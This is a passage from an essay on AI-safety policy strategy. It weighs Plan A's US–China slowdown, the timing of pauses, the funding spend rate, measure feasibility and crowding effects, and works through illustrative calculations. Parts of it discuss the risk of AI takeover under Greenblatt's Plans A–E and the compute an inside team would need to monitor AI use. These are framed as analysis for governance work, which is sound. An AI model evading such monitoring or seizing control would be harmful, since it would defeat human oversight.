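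A movement can also divide its work. One organisation can campaign for the strong measure while another does the preparatory work, and the organisations with the best contacts for a quick campaign don't need to do that work first.

### Plan A and the argument about badly timed slowdowns

A slowdown of AI development can come too early, because governments may be able to sustain it for only a limited time. This differs from the cases discussed so far, in which adopting a strong measure earlier was always better.

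The AI Futures Project published Plan A, its proposal for slowing AI development, in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control the supply of AI chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that both sides can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the top human experts, and those systems spend roughly a decade working on how to make more powerful AI safe.

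Plan A opposes an indefinite slowdown, partly because treaties break down. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after less than three years. Plan A also assumes that each country may hide about 1.5% of its chips, which could be enough to produce an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI will eventually need so little hardware that inspectors can't find it.

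One of Plan A's co-authors argued in 2026 that the length of a slowdown matters less than the safety work done during it. AI systems may have to do much of that work, so stopping while they are much less capable would give up a lot of help. The results also have to apply to the systems that turn out to be dangerous. If researchers had paused AI before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they would have had to discard most of their safety work. A verified deal would also let developers make larger sacrifices for safety. For example, they could agree to avoid models whose reasoning people can't read and use more computing power to make up for the lost capability.

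A slowdown that comes too early or is badly run could do more harm than good. Governments might use up the political will for a pause, and the leading developers might lose their lead over less careful ones. Factories would also keep making chips during the slowdown, so AI could advance faster afterward than it would have without one.

The co-author estimated the chance of a great future in three cases:

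| Slowdown | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years, well run, following Plan A | 95% |
| Ten years, enforced by crude limits on computing power with no exemption for safety research | 50% |
| None | 20% |

These figures are personal judgments, and no experiment or historical record supports the exact values. They also make the warning about crude slowdowns milder than it sounds. The co-author thinks such a slowdown could backfire but is probably better than no slowdown, and gives it a 30-point advantage.

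Suppose that accepting a crude slowdown rules out a well-run one, and that refusing it leads to either a well-run one or none. If q is the chance of a well-run slowdown after a refusal, then on these figures refusing gives a (20 + 75q)% chance of a great future. That is better than the 50% chance from accepting only if q is above 40%. Few people who follow US–China relations would put the chance of a well-run ten-year agreement that high.

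### Objections to the estimates

The 95% figure assumes the slowdown goes to plan. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what his team recommends. Another member of the team estimated that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or getting significantly worse within ten years. The same member separately put the chance that a secret project would overtake the deal, or be on course to, at around 20%.

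Suppose Plan A has a 50% chance of collapsing, and a collapse is no better than having had no slowdown. Plan A's chance of leading to a great future then falls from 95% to 57.5%, and rejecting the crude slowdown makes sense only if Plan A is at least 80% likely to follow. The crude slowdown could collapse too, so a fair comparison would adjust both figures.

A collapse of the deal could also leave the world worse off. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that even a well-run deal would keep adding computing power while holding back software. Total computing power would be about 100 times greater than at the start of the deal by 2033, and about 10,000 times greater by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal could therefore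 take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

Plan A proposes putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country can destroy the other's if the other cheats. Forethought doubts that a government would do this, because it would lose its own data centres and much of its economy, and the cheat might already have copied its best models elsewhere. The alternative is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. Breaking the deal would then be less dangerous, but developers might have to use designs that are harder to understand and easier to steal. Forethought leans towards trying this alternative first, because governments can add chips later much more easily than they can destroy them.

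How much this objection matters depends on the risk without a deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little danger. But if scarce computing power would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could cause one. Forethought is still sympathetic to Plan A overall.

### How early is too early

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also thinks the best time to pause may be late. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he models safety research as making moderate progress before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Once researchers can study the actual system, progress is very fast for weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year, and then slower. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. Bostrom, too,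 warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

This result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, many of whom would die during a long delay but might live far longer if superintelligence cured ageing. In earlier work, he found that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk and future generations count too. Haggstrom called the newer paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

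A second model by Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), gives more support to an early pause. It again starts from the point at which AI can automate programming. If development continues at full speed, AI outperforms the top human experts 18 months later, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A one-year pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, lowers that chance to 15%.

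As in Gan's other model, a pause gives safety researchers more time but prolongs the danger from the current AI. As development continues, less danger lies ahead and the current AI becomes more dangerous, so the benefit of pausing shrinks. After about 16.7 months, even a pause devoted to safety research raises the overall risk.

Waiting to pause can still lower the risk more than pausing immediately if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose their value. Gan tests a case in which productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. Starting the pause after about nine months then works best, lowering the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing immediately. If only one of the two conditions holds, waiting brings almost no benefit. So if AI has reached Gan's starting point, pausing immediately is at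 worst a small mistake in these cases. The model does not cover pauses that begin years earlier, for which the co-author's example of the transformer is more relevant.

In Gan's model, growth in computing power is an advantage. After a year's pause, a developer has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original research path with an eighth of the total instead of half. The rest can go to customers or safety research. Forethought worries about the same growth because the deal might collapse, which Gan's model leaves out.

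Erdil thinks it is too early to pause now. One argument from the debate was that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake. That is a reason to delay a pause, but a weaker reason to delay a law that allows one. Congress could give a regulator the power to stop development and let it decide when to act. Legislators would then have time to set up inspections and agree on conditions for a pause. An early law would also use up less of the developers' lead than an early pause.

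### Spending a fixed fund before the deadline

A funder with limited money also has to decide how much to spend now. Suppose a fund has $100 million to spend over two years, and the value of each year's work is proportional to the square root of the amount spent. Money left over when the window closes is worthless. If the window is certain to stay open for both years, the fund should spend $50 million in each. If there is only a 50% chance that it stays open for the second year, the fund should spend $80 million in the first and save $20 million.

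If AI will make the same spending twice as productive in the second year, however, that cancels out the 50% chance that the second year never comes, and the fund should again plan to spend $50 million in each year. A funder who expects AI to do much of the safety research therefore has some reason to save, but only if there is likely to be enough time left to use the money.

As a known deadline gets closer, a fund should spend a larger share of its remaining money each year. A fund that spreads its spending evenly spends a tenth of its remaining money when ten years are left, half when two years are left, and all of it in the last year.

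A more detailed model from 2022 has a single funder controlling all charitable money for AI safety. The funder can pay for research or for influence over developers and governments, and any money it saves earns a return. As it becomes better prepared, its chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In most cases, the best plan was to spend 5% to 35% of the fund each year, while actual funders were spending an estimated 3% at most. If AGI was likely around 2030 and making it safe was hard, the best rate was about 35% a year this decade. If AGI was expected around 2040 or 2050, the best rate was usually below 20%.

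In the model, saving for a distant date was seldom the best choice when AGI was likely soon. The exceptions were when the funder could do little in the near term but had a good chance of success after a few decades of preparation. Spending on influence tended to decline sooner than spending on research, probably because influence became more expensive as others competed for it.

The model's creators also tested what happens if funders get a warning of exactly when AGI will arrive. The warning made success more likely and also made it worthwhile to spend faster beforehand, which the creators had not expected. But a reviewer found that the value of money spent after the warning depended on whether the model counted it in dollars or millions of dollars, which makes that result unreliable. The creators replied that their main results assumed no spending after the warning.

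A bigger problem is that when one funder spends quickly, others may decide that the work is already paid for and save their money or use it elsewhere. Each funder's best plan then depends on how the others respond, as it does when a charity pays for work that a company would have funded.

Saving also has risks. More than half of the wealth the model used to estimate available money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November 2022.

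The model also assumes that funders can't change the date of AGI, so it can't be used to properly value a campaign for a slowdown. And it covers how fast to spend, but not which law to campaign for. If AGI is two years away, a funder who uses the model and spends quickly could still waste the money on a weak law whose main benefit is to make a stronger one easier to pass in year five.

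## How to count a measure's chance of being adopted

The strong measure's chances were given in the model with the one-year detour, but real campaigners have to estimate them. They often do this by calling a measure feasible or infeasible, which combines several different chances into one judgment.

### Four chances in a row

A measure can reduce risk only if it is technically possible, adopted, enforced, and not undone while the danger lasts. The table gives invented estimates for two AI laws. Each figure assumes that the conditions in the rows above it have been met.

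| Condition | Duty to publish safety plans | Power to block models |
|---|---|---|
| It is technically possible | 99% | 90% |
| Legislators adopt it | 70% | 20% |
| A regulator enforces it | 80% | 60% |
| Nobody undoes it too soon | 90% | 80% |
| All four | 50% | 9% |

Legislators are 3.5 times as likely to adopt the publishing duty as the blocking power, but the duty is almost six times as likely to meet all four conditions. The crowding-out equation includes only the chance of adoption, so an evaluator should reduce w and s to account for the other three conditions. If the blocking power removes 10 points when it works and the publishing duty removes 1, the reduced values are about 4.3 for s and 0.7 for w. This adjustment makes the stronger measure six times as good as the weaker one, down from ten times.

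A measure's chances of being passed, enforced and kept depend on one another. If legislators pass a strict law just after an alarming incident, officials will probably enforce it while the alarm lasts, but later legislators may repeal it once people calm down. Colorado replaced its AI Act before any court had ruled on it.

A measure can also do well on one condition and badly on another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty to halt the development of more capable AI. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist yet. By the time it does, better chips and algorithms could have made the treaty insufficient.

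Multiplying chances can be unfair to a detailed plan. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance of success have only an 11% chance of all succeeding, but someone who reads a two-sentence proposal that leaves out the same ten steps may well guess 50%. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn at first thought that the AI Futures Project's Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right, and only later saw this as a sign of how hard the problem was. His remark appears in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Larsen (2026) points out in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much detail. Until someone does, an evaluator comparing Plan A with its rivals should assume that the rivals also depend on steps they leave out.

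Multiplication also gives too low a figure if the evaluator considers only one route to adoption. If a blocking power has a 20% chance of being adopted through Congress and an independent 10% chance through another route, its overall chance is 28%.

### What a year's work changes

A campaigner needs to know how much their own work would change each measure's chance of being adopted. Suppose a strong measure would remove 10 points of risk, and a year's work would raise its chance from 5% to 7%. That work would reduce expected risk by 10 × 0.02, or 0.2 points. Suppose a weak measure would remove 1 point, and the same work would raise its chance from 60% to 75%. That would reduce expected risk by 0.15 points. The campaigner should work on the strong measure, even though it will probably fail anyway and the weak one will probably pass without help.

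Small changes erase or reverse this result. The two options tie if the strong measure's chance would rise only to 6.5%, or if work on the weak measure also raises the strong one's chance by half a percentage point. If the evaluator allows for enforcement and repeal, as in the table above, the weak measure comes out ahead, by 0.11 points to 0.09. No forecaster can tell 7% from 6.5%, so a campaigner with numbers this close should choose on other grounds, such as which legislators they already know.

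Thinking in odds can help. A chance of 60% is odds of 3 to 2, and doubling them to 3 to 1 raises the chance to 75%. Doubling the odds of a measure with a 5% chance raises its chance to 9.5%, and for a ten-point measure that increase is worth 0.45 points. So if a year's work would double the odds of either measure, the campaigner should choose the strong one unless its chance starts below about 1.5%. But the same work rarely moves both odds equally. A bill that is a few votes short can gain a lot from a few good meetings, while a bill with no sponsor may gain nothing.

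The first person to work on something may change more than the hundredth. In Canada, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI organized a cross-party group of members of parliament who signed a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. Hearings are an early step, and nobody knows how much they raised the chance of a law. Changing people's minds usually takes longer. In a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, ten-minute doorstep conversations with voters moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, though this is one of the more effective known methods of persuasion.

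### What makes a request feasible besides its cost

Cheap measures can go unadopted for years. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could check their orders so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Biosecurity experts have long wanted this, it costs relatively little, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but it was still not compulsory in the summer of 2026.

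A proposal is easier to adopt if people can understand it quickly. Mowshowitz expected that most people discussing Plan A would never read it and would reduce it to a few sentences, such as that the world should slow AI down and make a deal with China. An Axios reporter summarised it as a prescription to "slow everything down". A proposal for a total halt would lose little in such a short summary, but Plan A loses what distinguishes it from a halt, including years of rapid economic growth. Plan A may therefore draw objections to policies it doesn't propose.

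Compliance must also be easy to check, especially between governments that don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Inspectors could enforce this because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Bans on research are harder to check because people can develop ideas without a data centre. For these, the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and on the limited number of people with the skills to do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

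People with different worries can support the same measure. Scher and colleagues note that someone who doesn't fear an AI takeover might still want a halt to prevent mass unemployment, war or misuse. A halt may also attract people who simply dislike the technology, while Plan A would automate much of the economy before handing anything over to superintelligent AI. But a broad coalition can lose members once their particular worry is addressed. After the test ban treaty, the campaigners who cared mainly about fallout stopped campaigning.

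Similar considerations apply inside a company. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) imagines an AI company that doesn't take the danger seriously but employs ten people who do. They can introduce a safeguard only if it takes few resources and hardly affects anyone else's work, because colleagues will otherwise get it removed. Shlegeris sometimes gives them 3% of the company's computing power. OpenAI said in 2026 that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. At that rate, the ten could monitor at most 15% of the company's work.

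Even this may be too hopeful. One commenter replied that almost every useful measure affects other people's work, and put the team's likely share of computing power at 0.3%. The commenter later allowed that monitoring the company's own use of its models after the fact might cause so little trouble that the company would keep doing it. If so, the feasible safeguards in such a company are mostly ones a small team can run by itself.

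### Plans A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) links political will to the time it would provide for safety work. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which develops the most ambitious plan in this table.

| Plan | Who has to act | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
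| B | The US government, by securing a lead for safety work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by spending its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power | Almost none |
| E | Hardly anyone | None |

Greenblatt put the risk that AI takes control from humans at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. After also considering how likely each plan was, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better, even though the risk figures alone would favour everyone working towards Plan A. Improving Plans C and D depends heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Under Plan E, the priority would be to build political will.

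Some invented numbers show how this can follow. Suppose the world has a 50% chance of ending up in Plan D. Research that cut the risk there by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%, would lower the overall risk by 2.25 points. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by only 0.38 points, so an advocate would have to move about 6 percentage points to match the research. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the takeover risk under Plan A to about 19%, and with that figure the advocate would have to move almost 9.

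This comparison depends on what the two kinds of work can achieve. Cutting the risk under Plan D by a tenth may be far beyond ten people with little computing power. Campaigners can also make progress without moving the world from D to A in one step. If they persuade the leading company to spend a few months on safety, they move the world from D towards C.

Plan C may be less available than it looks. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked about 100 people, some 40% of them from frontier AI companies, how long a lead a company would have when it had fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answers were three months and a third of that lead. That gives one month for safety, half the minimum for Plan C. A show of hands is rough evidence, but many of these people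 probably know their employers better than outsiders do.

Some advocates object that the scheme treats political will as something to forecast and prepare for, when work can change it. The objection has some force against a reader who takes the plans' probabilities as fixed, but less against the calculation above, which estimates what it would take to change them.

### The case for an international halt

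Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. They think the only acceptable course is to prevent its creation until someone does. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power stations. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

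Much of the disagreement with Greenblatt comes from different estimates of how much the modest plans can reduce risk. Suppose someone thinks the takeover risk under Plan D is 95%, that good research would cut it to 94%, and that a halt would cut it to 20%. If Plan D is again 50% likely, the research removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to a halt removes 0.75. For this person, working toward a halt is the better choice even if a halt is unlikely.

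The AI Futures Project considered a full halt, which it called Plan S, and rejected it as unstable and hard to win support for. People who have war-gamed such agreements report that they often break down. Defenders of a halt reply that these critics are comparing a badly run halt with a well-run Plan A. They argue that once two rival governments had located their chips and opened their data centres to each other's inspectors, a full halt would take only a few more steps.

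That reply is about conditional chances, and it seems right but incomplete. If a halt has a 1% chance today but a 30% chance once the world has adopted Plan A, then work on Plan A also makes the halt more likely. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose comments Mowshowitz collected, doubts that Plan A would succeed as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on safety to reach wrong answers. But the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop, so this weaker measure could crowd in a stronger one. Scher and colleagues likewise include a version of their treaty that builds up to the halt in stages. The remaining disagreement is about whether leaders would notice the warning signs in time.

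### Professor Procrastinate

Someone may be able to carry out a strong measure and still fail because they won't follow through. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best outcome is for the professor to accept and write the review, and the professor could do both. But if the professor accepts, they will keep putting the review off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, which would lead the editor to ask someone else. Should the professor accept?

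Jackson and Pargetter said the professor ought not to accept, because what you ought to do now depends on what you would actually do next. Philosophers call this view actualism. Possibilists reply that the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action the professor could take. They object that actualism lets people escape duties through their own bad habits, so a lazier professor would have fewer obligations.

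Suppose a coalition can support a weak bill that is sure to pass and removes 1 point of risk, or hold out for a strong one that removes 10. Supporting the weak bill would end any chance of the strong one. If the coalition held out and campaigned hard for three years, the strong bill would have a 30% chance of passing, for an expected reduction of 3 points. But the members know that if they hold out, most of them will have moved on to other issues after a year, leaving the strong bill with a 5% chance and an expected reduction of half a point. Actualists would tell the coalition to support the weak bill, while possibilists would tell it to hold out and campaign for the full three years.

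The dispute applies only to what the coalition itself controls. The coalition can't choose how Congress will vote, so both sides would forecast the vote. The dispute also largely disappears for a single member, who has no more control over whether the others persist than over Congress. An organisation deciding alone whether to hold out should therefore use the 5%.

The coalition as a whole should look for a way to commit itself to the full three years of work. It could hire staff on three-year contracts, or put the money for the whole campaign in a trust that can spend it on nothing else. If that made the work certain, holding out would be worth 3 points, and even actualists would recommend it. If the coalition tries this and can't raise the money, it learns that it may not persist for three years while the weak bill is still available.

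Governments face the same problem with laws. A strict law that a regulator never enforces, like the review that the professor promised and never wrote, may stop anyone from passing a weaker law that the regulator would have enforced.

Kokotajlo reasonably defends Plan A by saying that it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Astral Codex Ten adds that Plan A can be a standard for judging politicians' proposals. But giving only that advice is like telling the professor to accept, because the audience also needs to know what to do if it won't carry out the whole plan.

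### The theory of second best

When people can't carry out a whole plan, carrying out as much of it as they can may be a mistake. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956. An ideal economy has to satisfy many conditions at once, and if it can't satisfy one of them, satisfying more of the others may make things worse. Suppose a monopoly's factory pollutes a river. An ideal economy would have neither the monopoly nor the pollution. But monopolies keep prices high by producing less, which also means polluting less. If nobody can tax the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may do more harm than good.

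A halt to AI development can go wrong in the same way. In the earlier race between a cautious company and a reckless one, each was equally likely to lead and the overall risk was 20%. If both stopped, the risk would fall to almost nothing. If only the cautious one stopped, the reckless one would be sure to lead and the risk would rise to 30%, even though one company stopping looks like half of the ideal.

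The direct effect of the cautious company stopping is harmful, but it may still be worth doing if it makes the reckless company more likely to stop too, which is crowding in. If the cautious company's example has a chance q of persuading the reckless one, the risk is 30(1 − q)%, which is lower than 20% if q is above one-third.

Plan A has a similar weak point. If governments let the number of chips grow but refused to put their data centres within each other's reach, they would risk the faster intelligence explosion that Forethought fears, with less to deter it. Greenblatt still thinks Plan A works reasonably well in partial or badly executed versions, because inspections and very strong transparency would achieve a lot on their own. These views are compatible because a plan can have some parts that are useful alone and others that are safe only with the rest.

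The theory shows that a step towards the ideal can do harm, but it doesn't show that a given step will. Anyone could use it to oppose any modest law, so a critic should have to name the missing condition and explain why its absence makes the law harmful. Laufer and colleagues do this for minimum standards, which can lower safety if they cover only the specialist firm. This is much harder to do for a duty to report incidents, because the reports would be useful whether or not a regulator could block models. When evaluators estimate w, they should assume that the measures likely to be missing are missing, because a weak measure that works only alongside a strong one can't substitute for it.

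### When calling a measure infeasible makes it so

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* called Plan A "pie-in-the-sky" and compared it to a fairy tale, arguing that brave world leaders are scarcer than computer chips. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, found the plan's broad outline close to what fairly competent governments would do. Mowshowitz answered the objection that America would never do it with "Not with that attitude", and added that anyone sure of this should work on an alternative.

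Suppose a strong bill would remove 10 points of risk. It has a 40% chance of passing if at least 30 organisations campaign for it and a 4% chance otherwise, and each organisation will join only if it thinks the chance is at least 20%. If they all believe the chance is 40%, they all join and it is 40%, but if they all believe it is 4%, nobody joins and it is 4%. A forecaster who announces 4% will therefore look accurate, even though the forecast may have helped to defeat the bill by discouraging organisations from joining.

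Together the 30 organisations would add 36 percentage points to the strong measure's chance of being adopted, which would reduce risk by 3.6 points, or 0.12 points per organisation. In the earlier example, one organisation could reduce risk by 0.15 points by working on the weak measure instead. But the 30 couldn't all do that, because the weak measure's chance starts at 60% and can't rise above 100%, so together they would reduce risk by at most 0.4 points. Each organisation can therefore have a good reason to choose the weak measure, even though if they all choose it, the group loses most of what it could have achieved.

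AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the text of Plan A, appeals to the same idea. It aims to advocate something that is actually good, and says that this can happen if enough people do the same. An appeal like this is easier to accept if nobody has to go first, so organisations could sign a pledge that takes effect only once 30 have signed. One reader of Shlegeris's post suggested that AI companies make a similar, enforceable promise to give way if a competitor proves it is far ahead. Some people who build AI might welcome an outside constraint. In Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes people in Silicon Valley who want someone to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

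Pessimism can also affect what officials hear. Of 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' consultation on AI governance in 2026, about 7% mentioned dangers like loss of control and fewer than 1% mentioned extinction. For another international consultation, around ten civil society groups prepared a joint submission that named no specific risk, though most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. According to a campaigner who refused to sign the submission, the groups feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole document. They may have been right, but if every group does this, officials will conclude that hardly anyone is worried, and strong measures will look even less feasible the following year.

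Some measures would stay infeasible whatever people believed. Optimism among American campaigners does little to change what the Chinese government wants, and it doesn't affect whether inspectors can find a hidden data centre. To identify such measures, an evaluator can ask who would act differently if everyone expected the measure to pass, and whether those people could get it passed. False optimism also wastes effort. If the 40% in the example is really 6%, the 30 organisations will give up a year's work for a combined 0.2 points.

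Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by giving both the chance of adoption if things continue as they are and the chance if a stated number of groups work on the measure for a stated time. An organisation that sees only the 4% can't tell whether a bill is hopeless or needs 30 campaigners. With both figures, it can work out what joining would be worth and how many others it would need to persuade.

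## A full calculation for two competing measures

Suppose a legislature has no law on frontier AI, and a campaign group wants a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The group can campaign for that law now, or it can first try to get a transparency law passed. LawAI defines a transparency law as one that requires developers to publish their safety plans and a description of each model they release.

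Every input here is illustrative, and none is an estimate for a real bill.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Risk that the transparency law removes | 1 point |
| Risk that the licensing law removes, including that point | 10 points |
| Licensing law's adoption rate if the group campaigns for it at once | 0.10 a year |
| Time needed to pass the transparency law | 1 year, certain to pass, with no chance of the licensing law meanwhile |
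| Licensing law's adoption rate afterwards | 0.15 (crowding in), 0.10 (no effect) or 0.07 (crowding out) |
| Time window | 8 years or 2 years |

In the case with eight years left and crowding in, seven years remain once the transparency law has passed, so the chance of getting the licensing law is 1 − e^(−0.15 × 7), or 65%. That contributes 10 × 0.65 = 6.5 points. In the other 35% of cases, only the transparency law is in place, which contributes 1 × 0.35 = 0.35 points. The total is 6.85, or 6.9 after rounding.

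The other cases work the same way. The figures are expected reductions in risk, in points.

| Route | Eight years left | Two years left |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing law at once | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Transparency law first, crowding in | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Transparency law first, no effect | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Transparency law first, crowding out | 4.5 | 1.6 |

The two options nearly tie when the transparency law has no effect on the rate, but this is a coincidence of the inputs. The group gives up a year of campaigning at a rate of 0.10 to get the transparency law, and each removes about a tenth of the risk that the licensing law could still remove.

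Crowding in or out matters much more in the long window. The best and worst cases for the transparency law differ by 2.4 points with eight years left and by about 0.6 with two.

### When the danger arrives

The calculation assumes that a law counts in full no matter when in the window it passes, as if all the danger came on the last day. That might suit a single dangerous system that developers are expected to build at a known time, but not a danger that is present all along, such as misuse of models already on sale.

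If the danger is spread evenly over the window, a law passed halfway through removes only half as much risk.

| Route, with the danger spread evenly | Eight years left | Two years left |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing law at once | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Transparency law first, crowding in | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Transparency law first, no effect | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Transparency law first, crowding out | 2.5 | 0.7 |

The comparison hardly changes with eight years left. If only two years are left, the direct route becomes best in every case, because the transparency law takes half that time to pass and can remove at most half a point.

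A slow start for the licensing law has the opposite effect. Suppose the law took 18 months to take effect, like most of the SAFE AI Act, and all the danger again came at the end. With two years left, the direct route would remove only 0.5 points, because the law would have to pass within six months to take effect in time. The transparency law would still remove its full point, regardless of its effect on the rate. The SAFE AI Act might do better, since Hashim and colleagues note that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

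So before a group with little time left argues about crowding out, it should decide when it expects the danger and how soon each law would start to work.

### Changing the other inputs

These variations go back to the first set of assumptions, in which a law counts in full whenever it passes.

If the transparency law fails, the group loses a year and returns to a rate of 0.10. Suppose that passing the transparency law would crowd in the licensing law. With eight years left, trying for the transparency law first is still better if its chance of passing is at least 26%. With two years left, the chance must be at least 66%. If passing the transparency law would not affect the rate, the chance must be at least 95% even with eight years left.

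**The transparency law may remove more risk.** If it crowds out the licensing law, it has to remove at least 2.7 points to be the better first step with eight years left. With two years left, it has to remove only 1.2 points, because there is less for it to displace.

**The licensing law may be far stronger.** Suppose it removes 50 points and the transparency law still removes 1. If only two years remain, the group should campaign directly for the licensing law, because that removes 9.1 points, while starting with the transparency law removes 7.8 even with crowding in. If eight years remain, crowding in still makes the transparency law the better first step.

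**The campaigns may cost different amounts.** Suppose the group spends $2 million a year until the licensing law passes or the window closes. With eight years left, the expected cost of the direct route is $11.0 million. If the group starts with the transparency law, the expected cost is $10.7 million with crowding in, $12.1 million with no effect and $13.1 million with crowding out. The cost rises because the campaign lasts longer when the licensing law is harder to pass. This could change the choice only in the near-tie, and only if the group knew another way to remove a hundredth of a point for less than about $440,000. If the year spent on the transparency law cost $1 million instead of $2 million, the difference in cost would almost disappear.

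**The group could pursue both laws.** Suppose it splits its effort in the first year, which halves the licensing law's rate to 0.05 for that year, and the transparency law still passes on time. With two years left and crowding out, the group removes 2.0 points, more than the direct route's 1.8. With eight years left and crowding out, it removes 4.8 points, less than the direct route's 5.5. Splitting the effort may also make the transparency law less likely to pass. In the two-year case with crowding out, pursuing both laws is better than the direct route only if the transparency law's chance of passing stays above about 67%.

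### Finding the input that reverses the choice

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows British officials how to calculate a switching value, the value of an input at which a project stops being worthwhile. Its example project has a planned initial investment of £2 million and would remain worthwhile until that investment reached £2.58 million. Officials can then ask whether a 29% overrun is plausible, which is easier than forecasting the exact cost.

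In the two-law case, the most useful switching value is the licensing law's rate after the transparency law has passed. If a is the rate on the direct route and T is the number of years left, the two routes tie when the later rate is

(aT − 0.105) / (T − 1)

The 0.105 is the natural logarithm of 10/9, and it reflects the benefit of the transparency law itself. It would be smaller if the gap between the two laws were larger.

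| Rate on the direct route | Switching value, eight years left | Switching value, two years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.031 | None: the transparency law is always the better first step |
| 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| 0.20 | 0.214 | 0.295 |

With eight years left, the transparency law can cut the direct rate by almost a quarter and still be the better first step if that rate is 0.04. If the direct rate is 0.20, the transparency law is the better first step only if it raises the rate. Two groups can agree about everything the transparency law would do and still choose differently because one is more hopeful about the licensing law.

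### Turning evidence into a rate

To estimate the direct rate, an evaluator can start with how often similar bills pass. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. That is about 12%, but the bills covered subjects from deepfakes to biased decision-making systems, and a licensing bill would face more opposition than most of them.

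A forecast on the right subject is better. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) recorded a 10% chance from 18 forecasters, with a range of 8% to 15%, that before 2028 the US government would be able to veto the deployment of frontier AI. The forecast covered about two and a half years, so 10% is a rate of roughly 0.04 a year, and the range is 0.03 to 0.06. But it dates from June 2025, before any of the three current federal bills existed, so today's rate is probably higher.

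The conversion has to use the time that was left when people made the forecast. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* closed with a 1% forecast that a law regulating AI would pass before 2026, and none did. Even a forecast this low would be a rate of 0.12 a year if only a month remained, which is higher than the rate in the example.

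The rate after the transparency law is harder to estimate. An evaluator can't subtract the 8 to 19 points of support lost in the carbon tax experiments from the chance of a law passing, because public support and adoption are only loosely connected.

*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) reanalysed 1,779 proposed US policies from 1981 to 2002, which Martin Gilens had matched with opinion polls. More popular proposals were more likely to become law within four years, even after Enns allowed for interest groups' positions. Gilens originally estimated that each 1% increase in the odds of support went with an increase of about 0.3% to 0.5% in the odds of adoption, depending on the income group.

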